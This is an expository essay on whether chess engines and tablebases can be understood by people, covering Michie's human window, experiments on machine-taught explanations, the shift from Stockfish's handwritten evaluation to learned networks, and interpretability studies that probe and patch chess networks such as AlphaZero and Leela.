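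In 1978 the American champion Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook defended by Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which used the tablebase. According to Friedel, Browne started from one of the two hardest positions and failed to win within 50 moves. Browne then prepared for a rematch and, according to Rubery in *Mark Rubery Chess*, won the rook on move 50, just in time. The chess.com writer DavidMMIX notes in *Browne v Belle* that the last 16 moves were a series of zugzwangs, positions in which a player would be safe if they did not have to move.

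Friedel later had Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov try the same ending together at a tournament in Brussels. They also failed, though they tried it hurriedly in the press room after a day's play. Rubery suggests that so many good players are overconfident about this ending because it usually looks easy against defenders who don't know how to make it difficult. Players who had won it against people had some evidence that they understood it, but only against weak defence.

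Peter Leko, a future grandmaster, stayed at Friedel's house when he was 14. He said that he could of course win with the queen, but then failed against the computer. At breakfast the next day he announced that he had found the strategy while lying in bed, and he proved it by playing flawlessly. This is a single anecdote, which Friedel told many years later. If it is accurate, Leko learned how to win by playing against a machine that gave no reasons and then thinking about what had happened.

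Two bishops against a knight is a much harder ending, in which the longest wins take more than 60 moves. Roycroft tried to master it by studying Thompson's database, in an experiment he called "Expert Against Oracle". Stiller, citing a 1987 paper by Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko, writes that the winning procedure "proved to be quite difficult for humans to understand". Unlike Browne or Karpov, Roycroft could not blame haste or overconfidence, since he had spent much of his life on endgames and could look up every correct move in the database.

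### The human window

Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, had an explanation for such difficulties. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), he held that people's understanding of a program depends on the effort needed to represent it and the effort needed to carry it out.

Finding a move in a tablebase takes a single look-up, but a player without the computer would have to memorise millions of entries. A search that starts from the bare rules needs hardly any memory but far too much calculation. People can only use methods between these extremes, in what Michie called the human window. One example is the usual way to give mate with a king and rook. The rook shuts the enemy king in a box, then works with its own king to make the box smaller. Perfect play needs at most 16 moves, and this method can take longer, but a beginner can remember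 it and carry it out.

Krabbé's remark is less discouraging than it sounds. A tablebase gives the *fastest* win, and there may be a slower one that people can follow. Someone baffled by the perfect moves may therefore still be able to learn to win the ending.

The English grandmaster John Nunn looked for usable methods in the tablebases and wrote three books based on them. Rubery gives the example of the "third-rank defence", Nunn's name for a set-up in queen against rook where the defender's rook stops the enemy king from coming closer. In Rubery's position the defence loses in 19 moves against perfect play, but it is valuable in practice because people find it hard to break down. No tablebase contains this advice, because tablebases store how many moves a win takes, not how hard those moves are for a person to find. Thompson's program even gave away its queen for a rook in drawn positions,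 since the result was a draw either way.

Some individual results are also easy to understand once the computer has found them. Stiller gives a position in which White has a king on a1, a bishop on a2 and knights on f8 and h7, against a black king on c2 and a rook on h8. White wins if it is Black's turn but only draws if it is White's. The rook is trapped, because the bishop guards g8 and the knights protect each other. Neither knight can move without losing the other, so the kings race to the rook's corner. If White's king gets there first, it takes the rook. If Black's king does, Black can give up the rook for one knight and capture the other, which leaves White with too little to win. When Black moves first, White's king has time to leave its own corner and win the race. When White moves first, its king has no legal move and its knights must stay where they are, so it has to move the bishop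 and can no longer win.

A reader who follows this can explain why it matters whose turn it is, and could probably recognise the idea elsewhere. Stiller calls the analysis of the longest wins "fairly impenetrable" by comparison.

### Rules that a program writes

Another approach is to have a program turn the tablebase into rules. Early researchers used a program called ID3, which learns a decision tree, a branching series of questions about a position that ends in a verdict. Anyone could read each question, but there were too many of them. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) note in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees because they were so complex.

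One remedy was structured induction, in which a person first divides the problem into smaller ones and the program learns a short set of rules for each. This produced readable rules for some endings. Another was to limit the length of the rules. One early system allowed at most about seven clauses in a definition, roughly the number of items people were thought to hold in short-term memory. But it learned perfect play only for positions within a move of the end. In both cases, someone had to deliberately keep the rules inside the human window, because accuracy alone did not ensure this.

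Michie proposed a standard for this kind of work in 1988, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it in three grades. A weak learner gets better at its task with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches what it has learned to people, who then do measurably better than they would by studying the data alone. The ID3 trees met the strong criterion, but experts who could not understand them were unlikely to play better because of them.

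A tablebase meets none of these criteria because it isn't a learner. It is more like a complete set of data, so Roycroft was in the position of someone who studies the data alone. Michie's test compares such people with people taught by the program.

### Can a program make people better?

Nobody ran Michie's test for a long time, until Stephen Muggleton and colleagues did so in 2018, using a measurable definition of "comprehensibility". *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives their definition as the average accuracy with which people can apply a rule to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Participants in the Muggleton group's study could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a program had learned.

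Ai and colleagues then asked whether such help could also do harm. They defined the effect of an explanation as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{alone}},$$

where $C_{\text{explained}}$ is the average accuracy of people who saw the program's explanation and $C_{\text{alone}}$ that of people who learned by themselves. A negative $E$ means that the explanation made people worse.

Most people already know noughts and crosses, so the researchers disguised it as a game about islands. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource, which correspond to the lines on the usual board. Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine more, and then answered rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. During training, one group also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned. For instance, the rule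 for a win in two moves was to look for a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none.

The idea of a threat saves a player from working through every reply. Ai and colleagues measured such savings by counting the symbols a person would have to handle at each step. They predicted that an explanation would do harm if people had to search too many possible rules to learn it, and would bring no benefit if using it took as much effort as solving the problem directly. The results supported these predictions. Compared with people who learned alone, those who received short rules that were easy to apply did significantly better, while those who received rules outside these limits did significantly worse, even though the rules were correct.

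Researchers wrote the templates for these explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with language models. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possibly faulty parts in half. With eight such parts, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields only about 0.54. After training, participants chose first tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which can be solved with the same strategy.

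Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned alone, 62 read explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. Among the 56 people who had started well, those who read the expert's explanations did clearly better on the circuits than either other group. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

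The language models date from early 2025, and current ones might write better explanations. The way the researchers judged quality is a more lasting worry. Three language models, two of which had helped write the automatic explanations, rated them higher than the handwritten templates from earlier studies, including templates that had helped people learn. Their ratings therefore did not predict what would help a human reader. Ai and colleagues think the automatic explanations were too long for the task, while the expert's explanations kept to the main rule.

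All these experiments used small problems with short solutions. They show that a program can sometimes teach people a rule, but only if the rule is short and easy to use. Nobody has shown that such a rule exists for two bishops against a knight, let alone for a win that takes 243 moves.

### Where the opacity lies

Whether a tablebase counts as epistemically opaque depends on which of its elements are relevant, as it did with the chess network. If every entry is relevant, the tablebase is opaque, because nobody could know them all. But the rules of chess, the marking procedure and the proof that it works are enough to justify any answer, if the program ran correctly. A person can learn all three in an afternoon. In that sense the tablebase is transparent, even though players still can't say why the winning moves win.

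One could object that the tablebase does give the reason a move wins, which is that every reply leads to another won position. For the position with the king on c5 and the queen on h7, this is a good explanation, because Black has only two replies to king to c6 and White mates after either. For a win of 243 moves, the same kind of explanation has more branches than anyone could read. Even someone who could read them all would be like Susan with her multiplications, and would have to start again if one of the knights stood on a different square.

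People might fail to understand an engine's move for two different reasons. The engine may be using an idea that people could grasp if someone extracted it from the weights. Or the move may be good only because a huge number of variations happen to work out, in which case even a complete account of the network would contain no shorter explanation. Stiller's longest wins look like the second kind, but nobody has proved that they are. Karpov and Kasparov also failed to beat the tablebase with queen against rook, yet a 14-year-old worked out how to do it overnight.

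## Did chess engines become more opaque when they began to learn?

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the knowledge in the strongest engines by hand. That changed in December 2017, when DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, had beaten Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. Grünke (2019), in *Chess, Artificial Intelligence, and Epistemic Opacity*, argued that greater opacity was the trade-off for this success. Judging that argument requires knowing how each engine chooses a move.

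### A sum of named features

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played, Stockfish 8. Its evaluation function measures features of a position $s$ that any serious player would recognise, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature $\phi_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the evaluation is the weighted sum

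$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(s).$$

In a made-up example with five features, the program counts each feature for White, subtracts the count for Black, and multiplies the difference by a weight in centipawns.

| Feature | White minus Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | −1 | 100 | −100 |
| Pair of bishops | +1 | 40 | +40 |
| Squares the pieces can reach | +9 | 4 | +36 |
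| Doubled pawns | +1 | −15 | −15 |
| Pieces attacking the enemy king | +2 | 35 | +70 |
| Total | | | +31 |

White is a pawn down, but the program rates White ahead by about a third of a pawn. The table shows why, and also what would change the evaluation. If Black trades a knight for one of White's bishops and nothing else changes, White loses 40 points and the evaluation falls to −9. The real program had many more features, with separate values for the middlegame and the endgame.

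A sum like this is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, when one side is about to recapture, so Stockfish plays out captures before it evaluates. It also looks many moves ahead, assuming that each side will choose its best move, and saves time by alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black's best answer to A leaves White at +30. If the program then finds an answer to B that leaves White at −50, it can drop B without checking Black's other answers, because B is already worse than A.

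Alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of a search, but Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can change it. In one, it lets a player pass and stops searching that line if the player's position is still excellent, since a real move should be better than none. This fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move, so the programmers added rules to guess when zugzwang is unlikely.

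### A network and a tree

AlphaZero replaces the sum with a neural network, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Like Leela's network, it returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an expected result $v$, which here ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

A method called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. From the current position, the program follows promising moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the new value into the record of every move on the path. Then it starts again from the top. At each position $s$ on the way down, it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

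$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has found so far after move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigned to $a$. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried $a$ there. $C(s)$ sets how much the program explores, and according to Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), it starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits.

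For example, suppose a position has had 100 visits. The search has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and the network gave it a probability of 0.6. It has tried move B only 4 times, with an average value of 0.05 and a probability of 0.1. If $C$ is 1.25, A scores about 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 and B scores 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so the search tries B even though B's average value is lower. If that average stays the same, B's score falls below A's after four more visits and the search returns to A. When time runs out, AlphaZero, like Leela, plays the move with the most visits.

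During self-play training, the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted result $v$ with the actual result $z$. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits each move received in the search. The last penalizes large weights. The network thus learns to predict, without searching, what the search would find, which improves the next search. Training for chess took 44 million games and about nine hours.

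### The matches

In the 2017 match, each engine had exactly one minute per move, and AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that people criticised the playing conditions and that AlphaZero may have had better hardware.

A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

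AlphaZero did this while searching far less. In 2017 it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In the later tests it still won when given a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

### What became harder to know

Grünke compares the two designs and argues that the success of AlphaZero's approach is "counterbalanced by an increase in the epistemic opacity of the resulting model". The evaluation functions support this most clearly. A programmer could say what every term in Stockfish 8's function counted. AlphaZero's inputs are also readable. They are grids of 64 squares that record where the pieces are and where they were over the last few turns, along with information such as castling rights. But nobody assigned a meaning to anything between those inputs and the outputs, so researchers have had to look for chess concepts there by experiment.

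The engines also differ, less obviously, in how their searches score a move. In alpha-beta search, a move's score is the evaluation of a single position, the last one in the principal variation. A player could follow Stockfish 8's line to that position and see what went into its score, for instance that White had a pawn less but a strong attack. The player might then disagree about what the attack was worth. AlphaZero's value for a move is an average over all the positions it found after that move, which may number thousands, so no single position accounts for it. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a network because the large errors it sometimes makes tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest of them to the root of the search tree.

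A network's preference for a move may sometimes have no chess reason behind it. ChessBase gives the preferences of four AlphaZero networks from separate training runs in a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of them gave about 90 percent of the probability to developing a knight on Black's third move. The other two gave almost as much to a pawn move, 3...a6. Masters have played both moves for generations. The explanation for a network's preference for the pawn move would probably be its random starting weights and the games that happened to follow, which would not help a player choose between the moves.

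### Was the old Stockfish transparent?

With a minute for each move, Stockfish 8 searched about 4.2 billion positions. A person who spent one second on each position would need 133 years to go through them. AlphaZero's 4.8 million would take 56 days, not counting the long calculation the network does for each one. No player could follow either search, so if the searched positions count as relevant, both engines are opaque in Humphreys' all-or-nothing sense. Grünke's comparison needs a notion of opacity that comes in degrees, such as Beisbart's.

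Even by that measure, Stockfish was not especially transparent. According to *How the Artificial-Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games*, David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, listed more than fifty parts in Stockfish, whereas AlphaZero has two, the network and the tree search. Stockfish's parts also interact. One rule decides which moves to examine first, another reduces the search depth for moves late in that order, and a third abandons lines that look hopeless. A programmer can explain each rule separately and still be unable to say which one caused the engine to overlook a sacrifice.

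The names of the evaluation terms were also less informative than they look. "King safety" correctly describes what the code counts, but not why the weight should be 35 rather than 28. Programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and kept whatever won more test games, so a tuned weight may compensate for a fault elsewhere in the program.

In a later paper, which Boge summarises in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Grünke and Boge add a third depth of opacity to Humphreys' two. They call a process *fundamentally* opaque if nobody at all could know all its relevant elements. They also distinguish opacity that comes from complexity from opacity that belongs to a method. Their example is scientific measurement, where even the makers of an instrument know some of its behaviour only from experience. Boge concludes that AI adds no new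 depth of opacity. Machine learning is unusual in leaving the discovery of facts to the machine, but scientists had used methods with opacity built into them long before it.

This does not contradict Grünke's argument about chess, since AlphaZero can be harder to understand than Stockfish without being opaque in a new way. But it weakens the contrast between the two engines, because Stockfish's developers also kept things that worked without fully knowing why. AlphaZero's designers did the same in the part they wrote themselves. According to the Charles University lecture, they reported no experiments to support the constants in the selection rule and never discussed why they had modified an older formula to get it.

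Some strong players even found AlphaZero's games easier to understand than those of traditional engines. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of its games with Natasha Regan for a book. Sadler saw pieces that "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power", and said that traditional engines could drift when a position offered nothing concrete to calculate. This is one expert's impression, published in DeepMind's own announcement, and it doesn't explain what in the network produces that style. But players mostly want to know why moves are good, and a consistent style may be more useful to them than a readable sum of evaluation terms. They could check either engine's principal variation on a board, as Ruth did with the queen sacrifice.

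### A learned evaluation for Stockfish

When Grünke wrote, it was not clear that an engine needed a learned evaluation to reach the highest strength. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11, the last release without a network, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That is more than AlphaZero's lead in the long match, though the two figures come from games against different opponents, and AlphaZero never played Stockfish 11.

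Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could replace the handwritten sum. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". When a knight moves, for example, the program can subtract the first-layer weights for the old square and add those for the new one, instead of recomputing the whole layer. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor.

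The developers kept the search and replaced only the evaluation, so their tests come close to a controlled experiment on how much playing strength the engine lost by relying on named features. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points, even though it searched only half as many positions per second, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

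The developers kept the old evaluation in the program for three years, hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network. It never did, according to their note on removing it, which is reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). The old evaluation made up about a quarter of the code and had become unimportant to the program's strength. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. An engine that much weaker than its opponent would score about 19 points in 100 games.

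The two lines of engine have since converged. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, and its developers trained its network on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. The current version, Stockfish 19, followed in September and is up to 44 points stronger. Its developers also used a Leela network to rescore the training positions. The strongest engine of 2026 therefore combines the old kind of search with an evaluation learned largely from a descendant of AlphaZero's design. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in a recent final, almost exactly the margin by which AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8.

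### What is left of the contrast

| | Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the search | Many, interacting | Few | Many, interacting |
| Parts of the evaluation | Named features | No names between input and output | No names between input and output |
| Source of a move's score | One position at the end of a line | Average over many positions | One position at the end of a line |
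| A line that a player can check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Creel's terms, Stockfish has lost functional transparency in its evaluation, but its code and runs are as open to inspection as before. AlphaZero has a simpler search than either version of Stockfish, but its network is no easier to understand than Stockfish's, and DeepMind published only pseudocode for the program.

Stockfish 19 thus combines the part of each older design that is harder to understand. A player can still follow the principal variation to the position that gave the score, but the score comes with no breakdown. Although the version of Stockfish's network that Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared with Leela's in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* has only four layers, they say that people find it hard to understand what happens inside either network. Boge makes the general point that even in a network small enough to inspect,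 it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute.

Sadmine and colleagues checked both engines against tablebases, at first with almost no help from search. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish chose a move that gave up the win in only 2,388 of about 932,000 positions. But White was attacking the pawn in 87 percent of those failures, compared with 57.5 percent of the positions that Stockfish got right. Human players rarely miss such a capture, and Sadmine and colleagues offer no explanation. They had set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, well below its full strength, which may have caused some of the errors. With a handwritten evaluation, a programmer could at least have printed the terms for one of these positions and seen which ones outweighed the pawn.

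Developers have reintroduced some chess concepts as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats, which a code note quoted in *Stockfish TI is coming* describes as pairs of pieces on particular squares, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Developers choose these inputs, but training determines how much they affect the evaluation, whereas in Stockfish 8 developers also helped set how much each feature counted.

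One user in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* objected that the old evaluation was better for human beings, because its elements matched those in strategy books. Comparing it with the network, the user said, showed how far a person could go and where the "inhuman" took over. Anyone can still make this comparison by running an old version, but the old version's terms explain only its own score, not the network's. If the network in Stockfish 19 rates a position highly for its king safety, the old evaluation may happen to do the same, but it has no term for anything the network may have learned that no strategy book mentions.

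## How much of a chess network's reasoning can be read from inside?

The terms of Stockfish's old evaluation can't explain the new network's scores, but researchers have used them to search a network for ideas that players already have. As it computes its output, a network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with the weights can record for any position. A probe tests whether the activations contain a given piece of information, while activation patching tests whether the output depends on a given part of the activations.

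### Probes and patching

To build a probe, a researcher first turns a concept into a function that gives a number for every position, for example 1 if the player to move has two bishops and 0 otherwise. The researcher then runs many positions through the network, records the activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one layer, and looks for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that bring

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

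as close as possible to the concept's value. The network itself does not change. A common score for the probe on new positions is $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Researchers usually keep the probe this simple on purpose. A more powerful one might work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then say little about the network.

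A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose an engineer adds a third neuron to the small exclusive-or network described earlier. The neuron copies the first input, and its weight in the output is zero. Before the change, no probe of the two neurons could distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), because both inputs produce the same activations. After the change, a probe can read the first input perfectly, but the network's outputs are unchanged.

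Activation patching would reveal the useless third neuron. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one, copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and lets the calculation continue. The clean input (1, 0) gives an output of 1, and the corrupted input (0, 0) gives 0. Copying the first neuron's value changes the output from 1 to 0, while copying the third's has no effect.

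Patching can also mislead because mixing two runs may create a state that no real input produces. If the corrupted input is (1, 1), copying the second neuron's value makes the output −1, which the network never gives otherwise. This is easy to notice in a network with three neurons but much harder in one with millions of weights.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it was unclear whether its network had anything in common with human chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to investigate this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took concepts such as mobility and king safety from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and wrote 116 more, for features such as pinned pawns. For most concepts, they trained a probe on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They repeated this at each of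 the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points in a training run of a million steps, to map where in the network and when in training each concept became readable.

The method compares the network's scores with two baselines, a probe's score on the raw input and its score on the network at step zero, when the weights are still random. For many concepts both baselines were low, and the network's scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the scores rose quickly from block to block and levelled off around the tenth.

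A longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that from 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe after ten blocks could account for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score. A second training run produced very similar maps, although AlphaZero's networks can differ sharply from run to run in the move they prefer in the Ruy Lopez. Probes for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept improving through the full depth of the network, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without the tree search.

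The probes could barely detect some concepts, many of them related to pawns. Others, including threats and the balance of material, became harder to detect in the later layers of a well-trained network. The network may discard this information after using it, or may store it in a form too complicated for a linear probe to detect, and the probe cannot show which.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays them out first. AlphaZero has no separate rule for this, so it would help its network to account for them, and the probe's errors apparently reflect this.

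Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the training from the outside, by looking at games between versions of the network. He received 100 games from each of three matches, which paired the network at 16,000 training steps with the one at 32,000, 32,000 with 64,000, and 64,000 with 128,000. He thought the first pair differed mainly in how well they evaluated material and the second in king safety, and that in the third the later network assessed more accurately which attacks would succeed. He gave these opinions before he saw the paper's other results, which fit them well. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from a weighted sum of Stockfish's concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, mobility and threats at 32,000 or later. Kramnik is only one expert, but the agreement makes it more likely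 that the weighted sum captured something a player would recognise.

Probes provide only correlational evidence that a network represents a human concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, and that they have no agreed value of $r^2$ above which a network "has" it.

### King safety by another method

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did similar work on Stockfish 14.1. That version still contained both the handwritten evaluation and the network, so they could compare the two on the same 100,000 positions. The best weighted sum of the handwritten concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores.

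King safety was the most interesting case. By Pálsson and Björnsson's measure of importance, it contributed 0.086 to explaining the handwritten evaluation but only 0.019 to explaining the network's. They then looked at positions where each evaluation gave a clear advantage to a different side. The handwritten function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network was more realistic. The network also recognised forks and pawns about to promote, which the old evaluation needed a search to find. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has found a better way of judging king safety, though they can't say what it is. The probe tested only for the handwritten formula, which captured king safety poorly, so the low score doesn't mean that the network neglects the king.

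The following year, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the concepts that probes detect best are the ones that matter most. They trained new versions of Stockfish's network after removing from the data every position with a certain feature, such as only one side having a pair of bishops. Each version then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one. The version trained without bishop-pair advantages was 21.7 Elo points weaker, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages was 10 points weaker. Yet probes of the normal network detected the two features almost equally well.

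Across all six features tested, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in playing strength was 0.69. It rose to 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network and the measure was how much its accuracy fell on the network trained without the feature. Six features is a small sample, and removing positions may take away other lessons besides the intended one. The better method also requires retraining the network for every concept, which often takes too much computation.

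### Looking ahead in Leela

Strong players often choose a move by calculating what will follow. A network could instead rely on what a good move usually looks like, and a probe for king safety doesn't help distinguish the two. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used patching to find out which method Leela's network uses when it plays without search.

The network is a transformer, the design used in language models, and it keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a number that sets how much one square's list draws on the other's. The network has 15 layers with 24 heads each.

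The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They discarded any puzzle in which a far smaller Leela network assigned more than 10 percent probability to one of the winning side's moves. They also discarded puzzles that the full network failed to solve, and kept only those in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

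In one position, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's moves separately. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until later.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose a change that spoiled the winning move for the full network but had little effect on the small one, so that patching would pick out whatever the stronger network had detected. Then they copied activations from the corrupted run one square at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

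Patching the square of the third move around the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares with no special role in a puzzle, patching the most sensitive one lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. One attention head, L12H12, often passed information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. For each position, the network calculates about 1.5 million numbers for connections like this. When the researchers set only the number for this connection to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

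Other heads match the way particular pieces move. A "knight head", for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. Blocking the information that the relevant piece's heads carried from the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe identified the third move's square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

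Patching and blocking show that the network uses the information, which probes alone could not show. But the puzzles are far from typical positions. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. The researchers also followed only one line in each position, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines.

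Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. In 609 puzzles with two good solutions, the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one solution often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as one would expect if it was comparing the two.

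Head L12H12 is rather specialised. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the next move goes to a different square, especially if that move gives mate. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head stands out. Cruz admits that the results can't show whether the network is planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way. A player who has memorised a standard mating pattern also has the later moves in mind when playing the first, so finding a later move in the activations fits either account.

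### Solved halfway, then wrong

The network solved all these puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines some that the network gets wrong. Its main tool is the logit lens, which skips the later layers and passes the activations after a certain layer directly to the network's output stage. This gives the move the network would output if it stopped at that layer.

The moves the network favours at intermediate layers form a recognisable progression. In one puzzle with a mate in two, it first favoured a queen move, then a greedy capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 993 after layer 5, then only to 1082 after layer 10, and finally to 2268 for the complete network.

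Sometimes the network favours the right move at a middle layer but outputs a wrong one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using the selection rules of the earlier look-ahead study, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it forgot. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6 percent end in checkmate, about half of those in two moves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. The network's separate prediction of the game's result still favoured the correct move in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

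To check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller than before, but look-ahead was clearly still working. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after the last attention step, so only the final block of neurons could have overturned it.

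To find out what overturned it, the researchers measured which chess concepts each layer favours. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ a probability of $\pi_\ell(m)$, and the move changes the value of a concept by $\Delta c_m$, the layer's preference for the concept is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

For example, suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 10 centipawns and a sacrifice worsens it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a king-safety preference of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If a later layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the preference becomes 9 − 4 = +5. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attack, and the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

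The researchers then changed the activations to weaken this late preference. The best setting reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choices, and the network recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions had much less effect.

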